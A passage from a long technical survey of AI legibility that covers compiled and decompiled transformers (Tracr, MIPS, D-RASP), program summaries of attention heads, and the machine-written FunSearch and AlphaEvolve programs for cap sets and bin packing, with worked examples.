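For example, the model could store `is_x` + `frac` in one place and `is_x` − `frac` in another, instead of storing the two variables separately. At the last position of x a c x, where the variables are 1 and 1/2, the stream would then contain 1.5 and 0.5. A later layer that needs `is_x` can add the two numbers and halve the result, so with suitably adjusted weights the model gives exactly the same answers. But neither number has a meaning on its own. With 14 numbers mixed together, someone who didn't know the mixture would find it much harder to recover the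 variables, while the person who chose it could undo it immediately.

The two models compute the same function by the same steps and differ only in how hard it is to find the key. This supports Clancey's later view of the glass box, that transparency depends on what the people looking at a system know as well as on the system itself. A network can therefore implement a readable program and still be unreadable to the people who have to inspect it.

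### What compression did

Real transformers don't reserve a separate place for every variable. They are thought to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called *superposition*. Lindner and colleagues reproduced this by compressing the fraction model's 14 numbers into fewer. They froze the model's own weights and trained only a single table of weights, which converts between the full list and a shorter one, to make the compressed model match the original's final output and its output at each layer.

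The model worked essentially as well with six numbers as with 14, but got worse with fewer than six. With eight, the variables needed for the answer mostly stayed separate. The compression discarded the numbers representing the tokens a, b and c, since the program only needs to know whether a token is "x". The numbers that encode positions overlapped. Lindner and colleagues could see this only because they knew what the original 14 numbers meant.

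The RASP program for sorting counts how many numbers in the list are no larger than each number, which gives that number's position in the sorted list, and then moves it there. The compiled model records the position using one on/off value for each possible position. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers no longer matched the original's. The average cosine similarity between their outputs stayed at about 0.8, where 1 means that the outputs point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compressed model seemed to record as a single number.

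The source code stopped being an exact description of the network, even though training could change only one table and explicitly rewarded preserving the intermediate steps. Anyone who compiles a trustworthy program into a network and then tries to improve it by training would have to check again what the network does.

### How far compiled models resemble trained ones

Weiss and colleagues tested whether ordinary training finds the algorithms that people write in RASP. For each of eight tasks, they trained transformers of the size that the task's RASP program required, and most reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy. They then compared the trained heads' attention patterns with what the program would select.

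The two patterns were very similar on a task that counts how often each token appears. They agreed only partly on reversing a list, as *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) also notes. The head in the second layer picked out the token at the opposite end of the list, as in the program. The program needs the list's length to do this and gets it by reading evenly from every position, but the trained head in the first layer strongly favoured the last position.

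Transformers trained to sort differed most from the RASP program in the algorithm they learned. The program needs two layers, but transformers with only one still averaged 99.0 percent accuracy, whereas accuracy on reversal fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent with one fewer layer. The one-layer sorting models attended almost evenly to the whole list, apparently to count how many times each token occurred, and worked out the sorted order from those counts. This shortcut is sensible when there are few possible tokens.

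On three of the harder tasks, Weiss and colleagues also steered training towards their own solutions by rewarding the transformers for matching the RASP program's attention patterns as well as for correct answers. All three models scored above 99 percent, with attention patterns similar to the program's. RASP programs are therefore good evidence of what a transformer can do, but much weaker evidence of what a particular trained transformer is doing.

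Unlike language models, compiled models also give one definite answer instead of probabilities for the next token, and their attention heads either select a position or ignore it instead of weighting positions by degree. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model. They intended Tracr mainly for testing interpretability tools on networks whose workings are already known, and they regard passing such a test as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

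Researchers have since built larger collections for this purpose, such as TracrBench (2024), which contains 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method that converts Tracr models into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained ones. This removes the most obvious sign that a model was compiled, although somebody still wrote the algorithm inside it.

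### Decompiling Tracr's weights

Tracr can produce as many pairs of programs and weights as needed to train a network to translate weights back into programs. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) compiled a large set of RASP programs and trained such a network on the resulting pairs.

The decompiler reproduced more than 30 percent of the test programs exactly, and more than 70 percent of its programs gave the same outputs as the originals. The second figure is higher because different programs can compute the same function. If x is never negative, for example, "the absolute value of x" and "x if x is above zero, otherwise 0" always give the same result.

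The opacity of the network that wrote these programs does little harm, because anyone can check a program by running it alongside the original model and comparing the answers, or by compiling it again with Tracr. The larger problem is that the decompiler learned only from Tracr's unusually orderly weights, so its success is little evidence that it would work on networks that were not compiled. It was also about a thousand times the size of the models it decompiled, a ratio that would make decompiling a frontier language model infeasible.

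In 2023, Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen proposed another approach, which is to train a network so that it will convert to code. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes their method as restricting training to weights that correspond to a valid RASP program. Variables must take one of a fixed set of values, and attention must make all-or-nothing choices. The developer then gets a program that matches the network by construction, without using a decompiler. The method can't explain an existing model, because the restrictions must apply during training.

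### MIPS: from a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted ordinary Python from networks with no such restrictions. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, one function computes the new hidden state from the old one and the next input, and another computes the output from the new hidden state. MIPS has four stages:

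1. It searches for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It tidies the weights. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS transforms the network into a simpler equivalent and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It turns the network into a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a table giving the next state for each input. It does this by finding clusters among the hidden states and assigning bits or whole numbers to them.
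4. It searches for short formulas that reproduce the table and puts them into a Python loop.

To illustrate the third stage, suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between these values are all multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS therefore treats the network as storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5.

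For the addition of two binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two bits would produce. MIPS tried every way of assigning pairs of bits to the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. The core of that program is two lines:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, a is the digit of the answer and b is the carry. The symbol `^` means exclusive-or, and the second line sets the carry to 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. Children learn the same method for decimal addition, and the network had found it from examples alone.

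Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof tools, to verify that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. No test of the network could have established that, which is why proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" would use programs recovered from networks. However, the team did the verification by hand and for one very simple program.

### Two programs for one sum

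MIPS also produced an unusually clear example of code that is readable but not interpretable. The task was to add up the last five numbers in a sequence. Without the tidying stage, MIPS extracted a program that starts with a = 198, b = −11, c = −3, d = 483 and e = 0, and then repeats these lines for each new number x:

```
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
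next_e = a + b - e - 187
output = -next_d + 483
```

With the tidying stage, the variables all start at 0 and the lines are:

```
next_a = x
next_b = a
next_c = b
next_d = c
next_e = d
output = next_a + next_b + next_c + next_d + next_e
```

Both programs are correct, about equally long and use nothing harder than addition and subtraction. The tidy version clearly shifts each number along one place and adds up the five it has kept. A patient reader can work out by hand that the untidy version outputs x first and then the sum of the first two numbers, but the code doesn't suggest why. Legibility therefore depended on both extracting code from the network and choosing the right version among many equivalents.

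### The score on 62 tasks

MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in its benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, given examples of the same tasks and three attempts at each, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS did not. Michaud and colleagues made the comparison to learn whether extraction could find programs that a language model missed, not to rank the two. It dates from January 2024, and language models have become far better at programming since.

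The figure of 32 out of 62 overstates how often people can extract programs from networks. The team wrote its own tasks and dropped any that its networks failed to learn perfectly. The tasks were also tiny. Sixteen needed a hidden state of only one number, and the largest needed 81.

MIPS failed on some tasks where the network was close to a finite-state machine, because noise put a few wrong entries in the table and no short formula fits a table with mistakes in it. It also failed on networks that weren't finite-state machines. For example, when the task was to report which of several numbers had occurred most often, the network kept track using continuous quantities, which MIPS could not represent.

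### Programs inside ordinarily trained transformers

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a safety inspector would want, because its method works on small transformers trained in the normal way. The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program in a dialect called D-RASP. The program and the network give identical outputs, provided that one component, which rescales the numbers in the residual stream, can be replaced by a simpler calculation.

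The resulting program is of little use to a reader because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method therefore removes pieces that have little effect on the output and replaces tables of weights with simple named operations where it can. Huang and colleagues count the result as faithful if its predictions match the network's on at least 90 percent of inputs.

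Two transformers, one with a single layer and the other with four, were trained to find the most frequent character in a string. The single-layer model was converted into a program of 56 lines and the four-layer model into one of 16,201,616 lines. Both programs were then reduced to three lines. The short program computes each character's frequency, uses the frequencies as scores and predicts the character with the highest score.

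Other programs were less expected. The transformer that learned to sort searched the list for the next number larger than the one it had just written, whereas the RASP program counts smaller numbers. For strings of brackets nested at most four deep, the extracted program compares the totals of opening and closing brackets, and allows another opening bracket only while fewer than four are unclosed. Even the short programs can contain lines that need interpreting, because some steps matched no named operation and the researchers had to inspect them through charts of inputs and outputs.

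### When decompilation fails

Whether decompilation succeeded depended heavily on whether the transformer had learned a general method. The researchers trained their models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They decompiled the models for all eight algorithmic tasks on which a transformer generalized to the longer inputs, and for none of the three on which it didn't. On a set of artificial languages, they decompiled nine of the 14 models that generalized and none of the three that didn't.

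This fits an existing conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) had defined RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP, to study the question. Huang and colleagues argue that when decompilation fails, the model probably relies on a tangle of heuristics rather than a short program, so they treat the failure as a finding about the model. They may be right about most cases, but a failed extraction can't show by itself whether no short program exists or the method failed to find it, and five models that generalised well still couldn't be decompiled.

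If they are right, the method works best on networks that have learned a clean general rule, which are the least likely to behave unexpectedly. For safety, people most need to read the networks that behave well in tests and strangely elsewhere, but there may be no short program that describes them.

A program can meet the 90 percent threshold and still disagree with its network on one input in ten. A researcher can learn a great deal about the algorithm from such a program, but a proof about the program would not carry over to the network, since the disagreements might include the cases the proof was meant to cover.

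### Python for 1,664 attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, moved to real language models and tried to explain them one attention head at a time. They produced a Python program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models: BERT-base (144), GPT-2-small (144), TinyLlama-1.1B (704) and Llama-3B (672).

They first recorded each head's attention while the model processed short, simple stories. They summarised the strongest connections in a prompt and asked another language model to write a function to predict the head's full table of attention weights from a sentence's text. They then showed the language model its best and worst predictions and let it revise the function once. The final library came from fewer than 4,000 candidate functions and cost about $150.

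The researchers scored each program by comparing its predicted table with the real one. They used intersection over union, which adds up the smaller of the two weights at each entry and divides by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives 80 percent of its attention to one token and 20 percent to another, while the program predicts 100 percent for the first. The smaller weights add up to 0.8 and the larger to 1.2, so the score is 0.67. A score of two thirds therefore means the program puts about 80 percent of the attention in the right place.

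When each head was matched with the best program in the library, the average score was 69 percent for GPT-2, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama-3B. An appendix gives lower averages for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61 and 67 percent, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The fit was worst for BERT, whose heads can read forwards as well as backwards. On all four models, the programs scored higher than simple baselines such as picking a token at random.

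### Replacing heads and deleting them

A program that predicts a head's attention may still miss what matters about it, so Hayes and colleagues put their programs into the running models, starting with the heads their programs fitted best. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

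Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent on average, which would take a model from 10 to 11.6. Programs from the wrong category, such as one about grammar for a head that tracks position, raised perplexity by more than 1,000 percent once they had replaced 5 to 10 percent of the heads, so the choice of program clearly matters.

Deleting heads is a tougher comparison, because many heads in a language model contribute very little. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues suggest the heads that programs fit best are mostly "attention sinks", which direct nearly all their attention to the first token and do little else, so a program for one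 is easy to write but almost unnecessary.

The same problem affects their most striking claim. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, they could replace 30 to 40 percent of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy, and they conclude that their programs almost completely capture what those heads do. But deleting heads gave nearly the same accuracy, up to about half of them in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. If a model does equally well without a head, its accuracy with a program in that head's place can't show that the program is right. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence.

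The programs also replace only a head's attention weights, which determine where it reads from. The network's original weights still determine what it copies. A reader might therefore learn from a program that a head attends to the previous noun without learning what the head does with that noun.

### Programs written for a different head

Hayes and colleagues scored each head against its own program and against every other program in the library. A program written for a different head fitted better for 95.8 percent of the heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent of those in TinyLlama. Using the best program in the library for each head raised the average score from 46 to 61 percent in GPT-2 and from 28 to 67 percent in TinyLlama. The researchers did not run this comparison for Llama-3B.

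In TinyLlama, the program written for a head was the best one for that head in about one case out of 704, roughly what choosing programs at random would give. The language model had studied examples of each head's behaviour before writing its program, but in TinyLlama this seems not to have made the program any better suited to that head than to others.

One defense of the programs is that a good explanation should apply to more than one case. Like a law of physics first proposed for a different object, a program written for one head can still predict another head's attention on new sentences. Many heads in these models behave alike, so a small library of patterns may describe them accurately.

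That defence works for prediction, but explaining a head also means describing its function. Suppose a program's comments describe how a head links verbs to their subjects, but the program best fits a different head because both heads usually attend to a nearby word. The comments would then describe the wrong head. It would be more accurate to call these programs compact summaries of where heads attend. Like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, they allow prediction without giving a reason, but they only approximate the heads' behaviour, whereas MYCIN applied its rules exactly.

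### Neural and symbolic after translation

These translations make it hard to treat "neural" and "symbolic" as two kinds of machine. Tracr's fraction model is a neural network that carries out three lines of code. The four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character can be described just as well by 16 million lines of D-RASP. If being symbolic only meant having an exact description in a programming language, many networks would already qualify without being any easier to understand.

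Symbolic systems and neural networks still differ in how their knowledge is written down and, usually, in how it got there. In a symbolic system, a person or a program has divided the work into parts with stable meanings and kept their names. Training a network does not reward either step, though it sometimes produces such parts anyway. Legibility depends on whether a short description with meaningful parts exists, whether anyone can find it, and how closely it matches what the system does. Symbolic notation helps with all three but does not guarantee them, as the untidy program for adding five numbers shows.

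Tracr can compile any program that fits its version of RASP, but recovering a program from a trained transformer depends on whether training happened to produce a compact one. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied, but they think it might contain short programs for particular jobs. Other researchers have already found attention heads in real language models that continue a repeated phrase by looking up what followed it last time, the same algorithm that Huang and colleagues extracted from a small transformer trained to copy strings.

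## FunSearch and the test of its bin-packing programs, 2023–2026

Decompilers such as MIPS try to recover a program from inside a trained network. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, instead uses a network to write programs and keeps the ones that score well. The programs are ordinary Python functions, short enough to print in full, and FunSearch's developers presented them as something people could read and learn from. Specialists have since analyzed two of them line by line, so FunSearch is a good test of how legible machine-written code is.

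### How the search works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, divide the work between people and the search. A person writes an evaluator, which scores candidate programs, and a skeleton, the part of the program that never changes. The skeleton is usually a greedy algorithm, which builds a solution one choice at a time. FunSearch rewrites only the function that gives each possible choice a priority. It works as follows:

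1. It sets up ten separate populations of programs, called islands, and starts each with a copy of the same simple function.
2. It picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
3. It puts both programs in a prompt, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, and adds the first line of an empty version 2.
4. A language model writes the rest of version 2. The model, Codey, had trained on a large body of code but not on these problems.
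5. The evaluator runs the new function within limits on time and memory. FunSearch discards it if it fails, and otherwise stores it on the same island with its score.
6. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each one with the best program from a surviving island.

For the draw in step 2, FunSearch groups programs that have the same scores on every test input. It divides each group's score by a number called the temperature, then turns the results into probabilities with the same formula that attention heads use to turn scores into weights. When the temperature is low, FunSearch almost always draws the best programs. It lowers the temperature gradually as an island fills up and raises it again after every 30,000 programs, so that weaker programs with unusual approaches are more likely to be drawn. The separate islands also help preserve variety by keeping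 one early success from dominating the whole search.

A search typically needs about a million attempts. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the language model makes little use of the problem's context, and describe it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". The supplement to their paper shows that those ideas still matter, because the search did clearly worse with random code edits in place of the model, even after more than 50 million programs.

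Nobody has to understand or trust the language model, because the evaluator's scores determine which programs are kept. But the evaluator measures only the score, so the search doesn't directly favor understandable programs, except through its preference for short code.

### What mathematicians learned from the cap-set program

The cap-set problem concerns vectors, here lists of n entries that are each 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to collect as many as possible without any three adding up to zero modulo 3, where 3 counts as 0. Geometrically, no three may lie on a line. With two entries, the vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Including 22 would break the rule, because 00, 11 and 22 add up to 33, which counts as 00. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only for n up to six.

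FunSearch's skeleton repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that doesn't complete a line. Every priority function therefore produces a valid cap set, and the score is the set's size. Omar Fawzi, one of the system's developers, said in his 2026 talk *FunSearch* that the best known set for n = 8 had 496 vectors. FunSearch found one with 512 in four of 140 runs. Anyone can confirm the result without reading the program by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs of vectors in the set, that the third vector on their line is absent.

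The researchers then worked out what the set was, starting by looking at its vectors in the order the program had added them. The first 128 contained no zeros, the next 256 had four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five. There are 256 vectors without zeros, so the program had taken half of them, and the researchers had to find out which half.

The researchers noticed that the code's priorities depended heavily on whether the second entry equalled the last, the third equalled the second-to-last, and the fourth equalled the third-to-last. They called each such match a reflection, and found that a zero-free vector is in the set exactly when it has at least two reflections. For example, 12111212 is in the set because its first two pairs match. With some extra conditions, reflections also describe the other 384 vectors. The researchers could then replace the program with an explicit construction,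 which resembles the Hill cap, a known set of 112 vectors for n = 6.

FunSearch also succeeded with admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. It found a program that builds a set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each. The code treats the entries in four groups of three, and rotating the values within a group leaves a vector's priority unchanged. The skeleton might still have broken this symmetry by rejecting some vectors, so the researchers checked the set itself and found that it was symmetric too. They then restricted FunSearch to symmetric sets, which are far fewer, and it found much larger ones. As the dimension n grows, the size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ for a constant C. The first admissible set raised the proven minimum for C from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the symmetric search raised it to 2.2202. The proven maximum is about 2.756.

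To make the symmetry easier to see, the researchers ran FunSearch again with a score that penalised programs for giving high priority to vectors the skeleton would later reject. They reasoned that a program that relied less on the skeleton would explain more by itself. The resulting program was about twice as long as the original, but they found its regularities easier to notice.

### The claim of interpretability

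Romera-Paredes and colleagues conclude that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable", by which they mean easier to read and understand than a list of numbers. That is a low standard when the alternative is a list of 512 vectors. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) went further in *FunSearch*, a blog post for Google DeepMind, writing that FunSearch "isn't a black box" and that people can easily inspect and deploy its code. They also quoted Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, who said of the programs, "When I study them, I learn something".

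The cap-set work supports Ellenberg, but it involved two or three programs that the team chose to study. The supplement includes many others without explanation. One of them, only a few lines long, matches the best known results in five different dimensions of a problem about error-free communication, and the researchers leave it to mathematicians to find out why. They also say they lightly edited the published functions for readability, removing unused lines, renaming variables and adding comments.

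### c12, a program that experts could simplify

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. Scheduling jobs on a computer cluster is one example. The standard method, BestFit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, which they revised in 2026, examined FunSearch's best programs for two versions of this problem. They call the first one c12. It packs items of random whole-number sizes from 20 to 100, all equally likely, into bins that hold 150. For each bin with room, c12 calculates how much space the item would leave and looks up a score:

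| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4–5 | 2 |
| 6–7 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 0.9 |
| 10–12 | 0.95 |
| 13–15 | 0.97 |
| 16–21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

The item goes into the bin with the highest score, or the first such bin if there is a tie. An empty bin always scores 0.99, because even an item of size 100 leaves 50 units free. The item therefore never goes into a bin that scores less than 0.99, so c12 never leaves between 8 and 21 units free. Five of its conditions only assign different scores within this range, and deleting them would not change any decision. They remained even though the researchers had removed unused lines before publication.

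Without them, the rule is simple. If placing the item would leave any bin with at most 7 units of space, c12 chooses the bin with the least space left. Otherwise it uses the first bin that would have at least 22 units left. The reason is clear once you know that no item is smaller than 20. A gap below 20 can never be filled, so a bin should end up either nearly full or with enough room for another item. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already described this strategy in general terms, and Herrmann and Pallez confirmed it and made it precise.

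### One decision by hand

Suppose items of size 80 and 88 have arrived. They don't fit together, so bin A has 70 units free and bin B has 62. The next item has size 45.

| | Space left | c12's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bin A | 25 | 0.99 |
| Bin B | 17 | 0.98 |
| New bin | 105 | 0.99 |

BestFit puts the item in bin B because B is the fullest bin with room for it. This leaves 17 units that no later item can use. c12 puts the item in bin A, which ties with the new bin but comes first in the list.

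If the next two items have sizes 62 and 25, c12 puts the first into bin B and the second into bin A, filling both bins exactly. BestFit has to put the 62 into bin A, which leaves 8 units there and 17 in bin B, so it needs a third bin for the 25. But if the next item has size 65 instead, BestFit can put it into bin A, while c12 has only 25 and 62 units free and has to open a third bin.

c12 is therefore betting that enough items will arrive to fill the spaces it keeps open. Herrmann and Pallez found that it used 2.0 percent fewer bins than BestFit on average over 1,000 random sequences of 500 items, but that BestFit did better when there were fewer than about 90 items. The original results also show c12's advantage growing with the number of items. They give the percentage of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum:

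| Items | BestFit | c12 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5.81 | 5.30 |
| 250 | 6.06 | 4.19 |
| 500 | 5.37 | 3.11 |
| 1,000 | 4.94 | 2.47 |

A reader of c12's code could predict any single decision but might easily miss the reversal below 90 items, because the code does not refer to how many items will come.

### c14 and its neighbours

The other program, c14, packs items whose sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles many real scheduling problems, into bins that hold 100. With 100,000 items, it came within 0.03 percent of the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79 percent for BestFit. It is much shorter than c12, with only three working lines. If s is the item's size, b is a bin's free space and c is the largest free space in any bin, the lines do the following:

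1. Give each bin the score (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³.
2. Reverse the sign of the score if b is greater than s.
3. From every score except the first, subtract the score that the previous bin in the list had after line 2.

The first line usually gives emptier bins lower scores. The second line leaves a positive score only where the item would fill the bin exactly. The program is still understandable at this point. It chooses a bin that the item fills exactly if there is one, and otherwise favours the emptiest bin, which is a new one.

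Herrmann and Pallez think reading the code stops being enough at the third line. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and the bins have 60, 80 and 100 units free, the last being empty. The first two lines give scores of about −33.5, −10.6 and −4.1. The subtraction in the third line changes these to −33.5, 22.9 and 6.5, so c14 puts the item in the bin with 80 units free. If the first two bins trade places in the list, the final scores are −10.6 for the bin with 80 free, −22.9 for the one with 60, and 29.4 for the empty bin, so c14 puts the item in the empty bin. Only the order of the bins has changed, and that has no bearing on how well the item fits.

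Herrmann and Pallez couldn't see from the code why this should work, so they ran experiments. They plotted the first line's formula for items of size 20 and 50, which suggested that c14 might behave like WorstFit, a standard method that puts each item into the emptiest open bin. To test this, they packed 50,000 items with c14 and compared each decision with the one WorstFit would have made. When neither method opened a new bin, both usually put the item in the same bin. But c14 frequently opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used one that was already open.

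The researchers then measured how much space WorstFit would have left in those cases, and found that it was usually less than about 20 units. c14 therefore behaves roughly like a rule that uses a perfect fit if one exists, otherwise the emptiest open bin that would keep more than about 20 units free, and otherwise a new bin. This is c12's strategy again, for much the same reason, since only 8.4 percent of the items are smaller than 20. The number 20 appears nowhere in c14's code. Even this description is approximate, and Herrmann and Pallez say they left out several other rounds of experiments because those were unproductive.

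They found similar problems with a program from Evolution of Heuristics, a 2024 system in which the language model writes a description in words alongside the code. The score the program gives a bin depends only on that bin and the item, so it is less opaque than c14, but it mixes exponentials, square roots and a special case for bins whose free space is more than four times the item's size. The description names these ingredients, such as a "dynamic adjustment" and an exponentially decaying factor, but doesn't explain why they are combined.

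### Two numbers instead

Once they understood the strategy, Herrmann and Pallez could write it down with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

1. If some bin would have at most a units left, use the one with the tightest fit.
2. Otherwise, choose among the bins that would have at least b units left, using FirstFit (the first such bin), BestFit or WorstFit.
3. If there are none, open a new bin.

On c12's problem, the FirstFit version with a = 5 and b = 24 used on average 0.71 percent fewer bins than c12 and 2.71 percent fewer than BestFit. On c14's problem, the WorstFit version with a = 1 and b = 21 beat c14 by 0.12 percent and BestFit by 3.39 percent. Many other values of a and b worked about as well. Finding good values took minutes on a laptop, whereas FunSearch can need millions of queries to a language model.

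The lead over c14 is tiny, and Herrmann and Pallez admit that it may have helped them to know that something better than BestFit existed, an advantage FunSearch lacked. Their rule also shares c12's weakness with short sequences. But it is clearly more legible, because a reader can see what each number does and which way to move it when the items change. In their workshop slides, *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (2025), they suggest setting a to a third of the smallest item's size and b to just above that size when all sizes in a range are equally likely, advice that nobody could derive from c14's formula.

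### Beyond the training data

The FunSearch paper tested its packing programs only on the kinds of items they had evolved to pack. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested c12, c14 and three other machine-written programs on 6,064 problems from 12 collections, along with five standard methods. BestFit came first overall and c12 second, while c14 came last in every collection. On average, c14 used 113 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with about 6 percent more for BestFit.

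FunSearch's developers had promised programs tailored to particular data, so c14 unsurprisingly does worse on other data. The size of the failure is still alarming. The program came within 0.03 percent of the minimum number of bins on one kind of data but needed more than twice the minimum on others, and nothing in its code indicates this. MYCIN's rules also did not specify where they stopped applying, but a doctor could at least recognise an unusual patient. Someone deploying c14 would have to know that it contains a hidden threshold of about 20 and that this threshold suits only certain items and bins.

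Sim and colleagues also had an automatic tool adjust the constants in the programs, using five new problems of the kind each program had evolved on. The tool altered four programs, and their overall results changed by at most 2.5 percent. The test couldn't show whether c14 can be adapted to other data, because the tuning used none. Tuning made c12 worse on the kind of problem it had evolved on, raising its excess bins on the 1,000-item problems from 2.47 to 5.16 percent, slightly worse than BestFit. So c12's thresholds are easy to find and change, but changing them safely requires knowing what they are for.

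### How much reading the code was worth

Herrmann and Pallez conclude that c14 is readable but not interpretable. They apply Kim's prediction test by asking whether someone looking at the code could have predicted that it would beat BestFit. This version of the test is very demanding. BestFit takes one sentence to explain, yet researchers needed mathematical analysis to find out how well it performs on random items. A fairer test is whether a reader can predict where a program will put the next item without doing all the arithmetic. c14 fails this test too, while c12 passes easily.

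In their slides from July 2025, they called programs of this kind "indeed (not that easily ?) interpretable", but in the revised paper they argue that studying c14 was no different from studying a black box. The earlier wording seems closer to the truth, because reading the code gave them a starting point that a complete black box would not have. They saw that c14 would favour an empty bin that follows a fairly full one in the list, and this led them to compare it with WorstFit.

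The cap-set program was more useful to its readers partly because a cap set is a fixed object with a great deal of structure, and the mathematicians could check each guess about it exactly against a list of 512 vectors. A packing program succeeds only on average over random items, so a reader can understand every operation and still not see why it works. Length made little difference to how easy the programs were to understand. The hardest of them, c14, has three working lines, and the admissible-set program became clearer when it grew longer.

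c14's opacity also does less harm to verification than to interpretation. The skeleton considers only bins with room for the item, so c14 can waste bins but can't overfill one, and nobody needs to understand its scores to be sure of that.

Two experts could also use experiments to find out roughly what c14 does, which would be much harder with a large neural network. c14 takes only an item's size and a list of free spaces, always gives the same answer to the same input, and runs so quickly that they could record 50,000 decisions and compare each one with a known method. A large language model accepts almost any text as input, and most of what it does has no standard method, like WorstFit, to compare it with.

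## AlphaEvolve and the programs it writes, 2025–2026

FunSearch's c14 was hard to understand even though it had only three working lines. AlphaEvolve, the successor that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can write programs hundreds of lines long. It keeps the same basic loop, in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator scores them, but removes most of the limits that kept FunSearch's programs short.

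### From one function to a whole file

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, reproduce the developers' comparison of the two systems. The main differences are:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it rewrites | one function | a whole file |
| Length of that code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language model | small, with no gain from larger ones | gains from the strongest available |
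| Model outputs needed | millions | thousands |
| Time to score a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
| Scores to improve | one | several at once |

AlphaEvolve's language model receives an existing program and returns a diff, which is a list of lines to remove and the lines to replace them with. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), 15 such edits turned a minimal skeleton into a procedure that found new ways of multiplying matrices. A reviewer can read a single edit quickly, but the final program is harder to follow because it builds up from many edits and nobody planned it as a whole.

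The option of several scores matters for legibility, because one of them can be a measure of how simple the program is.

### The scheduling rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known practical result is a short rule for Borg, the software that manages work in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

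According to the announcement, the rule also has the advantages of human-readable code: "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". This is good evidence that a large company values legibility in software it depends on, but weaker evidence that the rule is legible, since the announcement describes no test of whether engineers could predict what the rule would do.

Outsiders can't check the 0.7 percent either, because they would need Google's records of jobs and machines. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, found the practical results impressive but wrote that Google had not given enough information to evaluate them in depth. He also asked which mathematical problems AlphaEvolve had failed to improve on, and how much human time, computing and trial and error the successes had taken. Georgiev and colleagues later answered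 part of this by publishing failures as well as successes. But Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026), in *ImprovEvolve*, note that Google has still not released the original system, so other researchers work with open-source imitations.

AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips, and the change had to pass a check that the new circuit still worked correctly. Engineers can define exactly what "correctly" means for a circuit, so they could accept the edit without knowing how the search had found it. Accepting a job-scheduling program takes more trust because scheduling jobs well has no such definition.

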